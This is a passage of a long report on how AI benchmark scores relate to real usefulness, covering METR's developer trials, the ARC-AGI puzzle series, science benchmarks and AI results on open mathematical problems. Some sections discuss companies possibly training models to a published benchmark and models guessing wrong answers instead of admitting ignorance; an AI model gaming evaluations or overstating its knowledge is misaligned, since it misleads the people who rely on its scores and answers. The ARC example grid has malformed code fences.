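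Tests also tend not to check documentation, which does not affect whether the code runs but matters a great deal to the next person who has to change it. And they cannot check requirements that nobody wrote down. A team may have agreed years ago to keep supporting an old version of Python or to avoid a certain library, and a newcomer learns this when a more experienced member objects to their code.

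Benchmarks can also fail good code. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. The original problem descriptions were also part of long conversations between people, so they can omit details needed to pass the tests. Failing good code and passing bad code need not cancel out.

METR does not regard the rejections as proof of a fundamental limit. Human developers usually read the comments on a rejected change and try again, but the agents were not given that chance. Some of the rejected code might have needed only one more round of revision. However, each round takes a maintainer's time, and an agent that needs a lot of supervision may not be worth using even if its final code is good.

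The agents in the review dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Over that period, acceptance by maintainers may have improved more slowly than benchmark scores, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap between the two. If so, the scores overstated the rate of progress as well as its level.

### Two trials with experienced developers

METR had already run a randomised trial, from February to June 2025, to test whether AI saves time. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists on open-source projects they knew well, splitting up larger jobs so that each task would take an hour or two. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

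Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers believed AI was speeding them up. Their mistake matters for any attempt to measure usefulness by asking people. Someone who watches an agent produce in two minutes what would have taken an hour to type may not notice the time spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result.

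In some respects, the trial tested AI where it is weakest. The developers had project knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out of its own time-horizon tasks, so AI had less to add. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also held back large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have saved more time. The participant thought that newer models already needed much less guidance, and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

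METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports these changes in how long tasks took when developers could use AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
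| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates were more favourable to AI, but both of their intervals include zero. METR called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI.

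These choices removed the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, so METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the problem worse. Measuring the time spent on a task had become harder too, because developers may work on something else while an agent runs. The finished work was not always comparable, since some developers said they wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

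*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speedup in the second trial at 6%, with estimates of between 5% and 25% depending on the developers and tasks. Under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect, it estimates that the real speedup could have been about 20%. That would be useful, but modest compared with the growth in time horizons over the same period.

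### How far usefulness lags behind the scores

Later evidence suggests larger benefits. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, during the first trial, when AI was slowing down developers who believed it was helping. The survey covered different people, so the results could both be right, but the trial is a reason to discount the survey. METR's staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

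METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of the second trial's problems. All participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, chosen at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because everyone used AI on the same task, the experiment shows only that the newer model helped more than the older one on a task where success is a single number that anyone can measure.

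Models do worse on work without such a number. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update also contained a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

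The gap in programming has therefore narrowed but not closed, and the delay depends on what counts as useful. In April 2025, METR published horizons of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an hour and a half for o3. These were roughly the length of the tasks in its first trial, but developers in that trial were slower with AI. By early 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was saving them time. AI thus seems to have become useful to experts working on code they know well somewhat less than a year after it reached these scores.

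The delay is longer for agents that work alone. Naam's factor of 33 equals about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam also argues that agents' horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is growing more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. If so, the delay is getting longer. Nobody can calculate a delay for designing evaluations yet, because no model has designed one that METR's researchers would use.

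## Puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do as well as adults on intelligence tests and at board games, but could not see or move around as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because natural selection has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we still find it hard. If Moravec was right, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. A scientist's sense of which problems are promising may be more like sight than algebra, in which case an AI system could excel at exams and still lack it.

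### An uneven profile

AI abilities are still uneven in 2026, though not quite in the way Moravec described. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. It had also beaten a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game released after its training data ended. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored only 7.8% on a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet when Epoch AI tried the later GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's everyday tasks, the work fell short of what Epoch AI expects from an employee.

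Most people also find it easy to say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures how often a model guesses on the questions it cannot answer correctly. Its report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another of its reports that autumn, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate covers only the questions a model does not get right. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% means it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines to answer 16. At 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

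GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each ranked first or second on the firm's general index when it tested them, but one guessed about five times as often as the other. So a high general score is weak evidence that a model will admit when it doesn't know an answer. The guessing rate also hasn't fallen steadily. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it dropped from 92% to 51% with the first GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be slightly worse than the first version, unless the test settings differed.

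### Three generations of puzzles

The best-known attempt to test AI on things people find easy is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs skills it has practised. Each task therefore has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Here is an invented task in the style of the first version, where B is blue, R is red and a dot is an empty cell.

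```
Example 1
. B B B .         . B B B .
. B . B .    →    . B R B .
. B B B .         . B B B .
```

Example 2
B B B . .         B B B . .
B . . . .    →    B . . . .
B B B . .         B B B . .

Test
B B B B . B B B .
B . . B . B . . .    →    ?
B B B B . B B B .
```

The rule is to fill closed shapes with red and leave shapes with gaps unchanged. The solver should therefore colour the two cells inside the left-hand shape red and leave the other shape unchanged. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and language models receive the colours as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from version 1.

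Language models made almost no progress on these tasks for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while models reached high scores on one after another of the other language benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

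Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but each task combines several rules or applies them in sequence, so people need about five minutes to solve one. The winner of that year's contest, in which programs run on limited hardware, scored 24%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. No one explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. To play well, a player has to choose moves that reveal how the game works, which requires something like the tactical taste scientists use to choose experiments.

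The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, it scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 100% to allow a small bonus for beating people. For example, if the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels count more. ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the human number of actions, so an agent that finished every level just within the limit would score 4%. At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they must have failed to finish most levels.

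ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many games had six or more successful players. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. The models' near-zero scores were still striking because some people found the games easy with no preparation.

| Version | Launch | Early AI score | Later AI score |
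|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| 2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 89.2% (June 2026) |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version lasted about five years, the second at most 15 months, and the third less than six.

### GPT-6 Astra's result

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8% in early July 2026. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for it because its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation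 when it gets long.

| | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The hidden set has 55 games, so the better run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

In a run with OpenAI's adapter that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's original baseline, the second-best person, was harder to beat but gave luck too large a role, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's margin is large even though the median is an easier baseline.

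Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation, recording details such as the turn number, its position and the direction it was facing. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a maze-solving program for tu93 and added others for combat and patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people in its use of actions. Even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more first. After seeing Astra's results, ARC Prize concluded that this is still true of systems that search by brute force, but that the best models are more all-or-nothing and generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It described the result as progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, because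 the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Later models have scored higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores with the standard harness, while ARC Prize's own list shows higher scores but doesn't name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Score on ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

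Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the list. A forecaster using this benchmark to predict how the models will rank would therefore have to judge which harness is closer to real use.

### Were the abilities ever missing?

One reading of this history is that such gaps are temporary and a low score is poor evidence that AI lacks some basic ability. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described AI reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reason well only about subjects they already know a lot about. Eight months later, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed.

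Some of the gap came from how the test was run. OpenAI found that the original harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

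Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got much better results from models that predate Astra. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. These games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. Still, the result shows that models could already learn the rules of a new game in July.

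But the harness can get too much credit, because its designers can build their own understanding of the games into it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with three of the public games. On another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

A more suspicious explanation is that AI systems beat each version of ARC only because companies trained for a published target. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies now tune their systems to the logic of these puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on the public tasks from version 1. There is less direct evidence for Google's Gemini 3, which ARC Prize tested on version 2. The prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, but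 the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses.

Companies could train for these puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them and check its answers automatically, and the company can train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times might cover so many of the possible puzzles that few hidden ones would be new. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. It designed the hidden games in version 3 to be unlike the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder. But outsiders don't know what Astra trained on, and a company could have commissioned thousands of games.

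Targeted engineering can produce a high score on these games without the most capable general model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a compressed open model that ran without internet access. Using one graphics card for nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for version 3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, though on different games and under different conditions. Frieder attributes the system's score to many separate choices in design and training.

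If Astra's leap had come from a broad improvement, its other scores should have jumped too. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, while its score on version 3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness. It improved at long office tasks but got worse at some others, including scientific programming. This is the best evidence that OpenAI trained for the games, but it is not proof, since learning the rules of an unfamiliar game could be a real ability that the general index barely tests.

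Scores on one version have also been poor predictors of scores on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 in July but 7.8% on version 3. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly lower on version 2, at 89.2%, but much higher on version 3, at 35%. Some of the difference may come from the harness, but anyone who treated 90% on version 2 as proof of general reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-5.6 would do on version 3's games.

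Both readings therefore seem partly right. The low scores were weak evidence of a permanent limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving open problems in mathematics while it failed at the games. But there is also only weak evidence in the high scores of abilities beyond the games. Choosing informative moves is part of research taste, and Astra does it well where an experiment takes one move, the rules never change and the game shows when a level is complete. The tomato scientist, by contrast, waits months for a result and has to decide for herself what would count as success.

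ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize could define the correct grid or the winning state in advance for the earlier versions, but a test of invention will need a way to recognise good ideas that its designers did not think of.

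## Science exams and research projects

Solving ARC's games means working out rules that someone has already written, while scientists look for rules that nobody knows yet. Most science benchmarks also ask about things that are already known. The best-known is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by people who have doctorates or are studying for them. A chemistry question might list the reagents for three steps of a synthesis and ask how many carbon atoms the product has. Experts in the relevant field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unlimited web access and more than half an hour per question on average.

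GPT-4o scored 53.6% on GPQA, GPT-5 scored 85.7%, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 94.2%, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). The exam is therefore close to saturation.

### Questions taken from research

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a test from research projects that interested working scientists. They broke the projects into reusable steps, which they call scenarios. For example, a project to find new ways of making the malaria drug artemisinin includes predicting the products of reactions and working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The final set has 1,125 questions covering 43 scenarios, and a panel of experts reviewed every question.

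GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, the subset of GPQA that developers usually report. On the new questions it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Its scores also varied widely within subjects. In chemistry, it scored 0.85 on planning syntheses and 0.23 on reading NMR spectra.

A prediction of the level of performance based on GPQA would therefore have been too high. This doesn't prove that research requires something exams don't test, because the new questions are also exam questions, with multiple-choice or short answers that a program can mark. Some also require work that no chemist would attempt without software, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal compound from its structure alone.

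Song and colleagues also concluded that making models larger or letting them reason for longer was bringing diminishing returns. The full-size GPT-5 beat its smaller versions in all four fields, but it was only slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3, and clearly worse in eight scenarios. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its chemistry score from 0.53 to 0.60 but hardly changed its scores in the other fields. The evidence about size is weak, because OpenAI has not published the size of either o3 or GPT-5, and the two differ in other ways. Extra computing still helped with the hardest questions. GPT-5 Pro, which cost 12 times as much as GPT-5, correctly answered nine questions that every other model got wrong.

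### Projects run as a loop

Song and colleagues had models do repeated rounds of research on eight projects. In each round, the model proposes a hypothesis, such as a molecule or an equation, and a simulation or another program tests it. A selection rule keeps the most promising candidates, and the model uses the results to propose better ones.

A model's score on the questions did not always match its performance on the related project, and no model was best at all eight projects. Three models did poorly on questions about metal compounds, yet each found the best of 1.37 million such compounds for a particular electrical property within 100 proposals. In synthesis planning, the top models answered the questions well but could not beat traditional software at producing complete routes. GPT-4o, an older model, did better than GPT-5, which wrote more invalid molecules into its routes.

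A ranking based on exam questions would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a given project. The projects also left out part of research, because people had already chosen the goal, the set of possible answers and the measure of success.

### Simulated laboratories

Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) describes two simulated worlds that the non-profit built to test whether agents can do experiments. In ScienceWorld, an agent types commands to move around places such as a kitchen and a greenhouse. It may have to find the boiling point of an unknown substance using a thermometer and a stove, whereas an exam might ask for the boiling point of water. When ScienceWorld came out in 2022, models that got an A on a school science exam failed more than 90% of its tasks. By early 2025, the best models scored in the low 80s.

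DiscoveryWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 120 tasks set in a fictional space colony, such as finding the cause of an outbreak of illness. A task can take hundreds of actions. In April 2026, Ai2 reported that some of the best systems completed about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for people with advanced science degrees. Peter Jansen, who led the development of DiscoveryWorld, doubted that the newest systems were much better than those of a year earlier.

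Six months later, Huang, Zhao and colleagues reported results on ten DiscoveryWorld tasks in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). Astra completed all ten, Claude Fable seven, Gemini 4 Argon six and Claude Opus 5.5 three. Astra also completed 64 of 73 ScienceWorld tasks. Each model tried each task only once, and ten tasks are a small sample, but Jansen's doubt now looks misplaced for the best model.

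### Nearly perfect at physics calculations

The most impressive result comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, who often changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that the old answer was no help. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. To solve it, an agent has to understand a very brief description, rework the equations and write a program to solve them. One of the physicists who wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

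GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it still solved 46, so it must have memorised much of the relevant literature. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists checked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem it missed requires finding an equation that would produce a given curve, so the solver has to work backwards from a result to the rule behind it.

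Lower scores on other physics benchmarks partly reflect faulty marking. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six of these benchmarks. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. It had already scored 82.6% on the audited problems before they repaired any questions, so most of the difference came from how the answers were marked. The increase from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, is less reliable because the auditors checked only questions that Sol had always got wrong. Removing flawed questions could therefore only raise its score.

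Agents also do fairly well on longer investigations with a set goal. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), they work through several rounds of a research campaign on a limited budget. Astra succeeded in 13 of 18 trials (72%) and Opus 5.5 in 12 of 18 (67%).

| Tested by | Task | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Physics calculations, with web search | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
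| *Autonomous Science Bench* | Research campaigns | 13 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Huang and colleagues | ScienceWorld | 64 of 73 | 43 of 73 |
| Huang and colleagues | DiscoveryWorld | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Astra is ahead in every row, so the calculations correctly predict the order of these two models. But they don't show how far apart the models are in DiscoveryWorld.

### Subject, length or the lack of a question

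In physics, at least, the best models calculate about as well as specialists, so difficulty with the subject cannot explain why models struggle with discovery.

The length of the work matters more. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on scientific workflows with several stages. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but agents fully completed only 3.1% to 20.6% of the workflows. Small failure rates compound, so an agent with an 85% chance of getting each of ten independent stages right will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. However, Astra's results in DiscoveryWorld and on the research campaigns show that the best models can succeed at long tasks.

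In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what 12 models do without a set question. They put the models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. Of the 15 rooms, 14 each had one altered law of physics. They asked the models to explore freely and did not mention any laws. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs. The other 11 models never did both.

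In one room, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object briefly pauses the force. While holding a blue ball, Astra noticed the red one start moving again. It put off its planned collision test, measured the delay and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan instead of investigating.

When the researchers told Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%), up from 7. This difference could be due to chance, and the clue may have helped as much as the instruction. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40. The standard for success was strict. One report showed that red balls attract each other but failed because it did not establish how the force changes with distance.

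Even with a question, Astra usually failed to find the whole law. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) offers a likely reason. Its agents investigate simulated systems by running experiments on a limited budget and writing a program that describes how each system works. In one system, two populations affect each other only through two hidden resources, though they seem to compete directly. The agent has to work out that the resources exist, and software then fits the numbers. The score depends on how well the program predicts the results of experiments the agent never saw.

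GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. In 55% of the failures, the agent already had enough data, since the correct structure passed the tests when the researchers fitted it to the same data. Agents also tended to choose revisions that fitted their existing data more closely over revisions that better predicted new results.

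The difficulty seems to depend mainly on how much of the problem someone has specified in advance. Astra solves 98% of problems when physicists supply a precise question, 60% when it has to work out what form the answer takes, and 17% when it also has to find the question. The tests differ in other ways too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of leaving out each part. Having to find the question probably explains some of the gap, but working out what kind of answer to look for is hard even when the question is clear.

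### The case against "AI scientists"

Developers use "AI scientist" for agents meant to run a whole investigation, from choosing a problem to reporting the result. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents are useful collaborators but cannot yet do natural science on their own. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error in seconds. A chemist may need months to make a new material and must then interpret the result.

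Bisht and colleagues' best argument is about choosing which problem to work on. In battery research, a program can search for materials that conduct ions well, but scientists first have to decide whether conductivity is what limits batteries, or whether stability or ease of manufacture matters more. AI draws attention to whatever is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6%.

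They also argue that models learn from a misleading record, because journals rarely publish failed experiments or the practical knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory. This record contains few examples of scientists giving up on an idea. In their experiment, 12 models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses, though similar ideas may still be good.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed how agents reasoned in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records, an agent collected evidence but did not use it. Agents revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that three of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper autonomously failed, and that the problems included weak taste in designing experiments.

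These results may not apply to newer agents, since Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI. In the altered rooms, the evidence supported 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports, although most did not give the complete law. But seven of the other 11 models did not produce a single report that passed the same check.

There is also some evidence that models can go beyond what scientists already believe and sometimes learn laws that contradict their training. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested agents for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in virtual worlds whose laws differ from Earth's. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scores come from the best of three runs, with no penalty for false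 rules.

These results don't address the argument about choosing problems, because the researchers had hidden something worth finding in each world. Chandra and colleagues report that when they ask agents for new physics problems, the agents dwell on details that people would find uninteresting. They also report that when a problem proves too hard, agents are bad at finding an easier one that is just as interesting. They stress that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

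## Mathematics: from test problems to famous open problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that benchmark scores predict discovery. In July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. By September 2026, a model had solved nearly all of them, and AI had begun to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But people posed those questions and judged them important, so the results are stronger evidence of AI's skill at solving problems than of its taste in choosing them.

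### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Mathematicians write the Tier 4 problems to resemble research, and Epoch AI keeps them private to prevent contamination. A model can run Python code while it works, then submits one answer of a specified type, which a program checks (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

Mathematicians usually want proofs, but these are harder to mark, so problem writers have to ask for answers that a program can check. For example, a writer who can prove that an equation has only finitely many whole-number solutions could ask for their sum, which is hard to guess but quick to check. A model could still reach the right sum through an argument with gaps, and the program would mark it correct.

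| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

The middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last comes from OpenAI. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports the launch score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and gives Astra's score more precisely as 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of 41 problems.

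OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. That could have given its models an unfair advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch AI had held back, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of those OpenAI could see.

Errors in the benchmark matter more. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If models could not get credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score before the corrections was 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were 62% of the sound problems. That is the most extreme assumption, but correcting the test probably caused some of the jump from 38% to 98%.

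### Open problems solved since May 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points. The company called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. Similar results soon followed.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | False: points in a plane can have far more pairs one unit apart than mathematicians believed |
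| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | False: there is an explicit counterexample |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | Solutions of the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time |
| 5 October | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | False: slightly faster algorithms exist |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | True: the count of prime numbers stays very close to a standard estimate |
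| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | The answer is no: there is a counterexample |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False: some spaces match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly |

Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of these results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens an Anthropic model's proof. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a five-page paper signed by Claude. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the last result in the table.

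The timing supports the view that benchmark progress predicts the rate of progress on open problems. Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, and famous open problems began to be solved in the last third of that period. People who looked only at the open problems had less warning. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before, but the proof came three months later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

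Companies might be announcing only the problems that happened to suit AI, which would make the sequence less impressive. Yudkowsky replies that, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Similarly, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of ten top problems a month before the model solved it.

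### How a model disproved the unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for his open questions, asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

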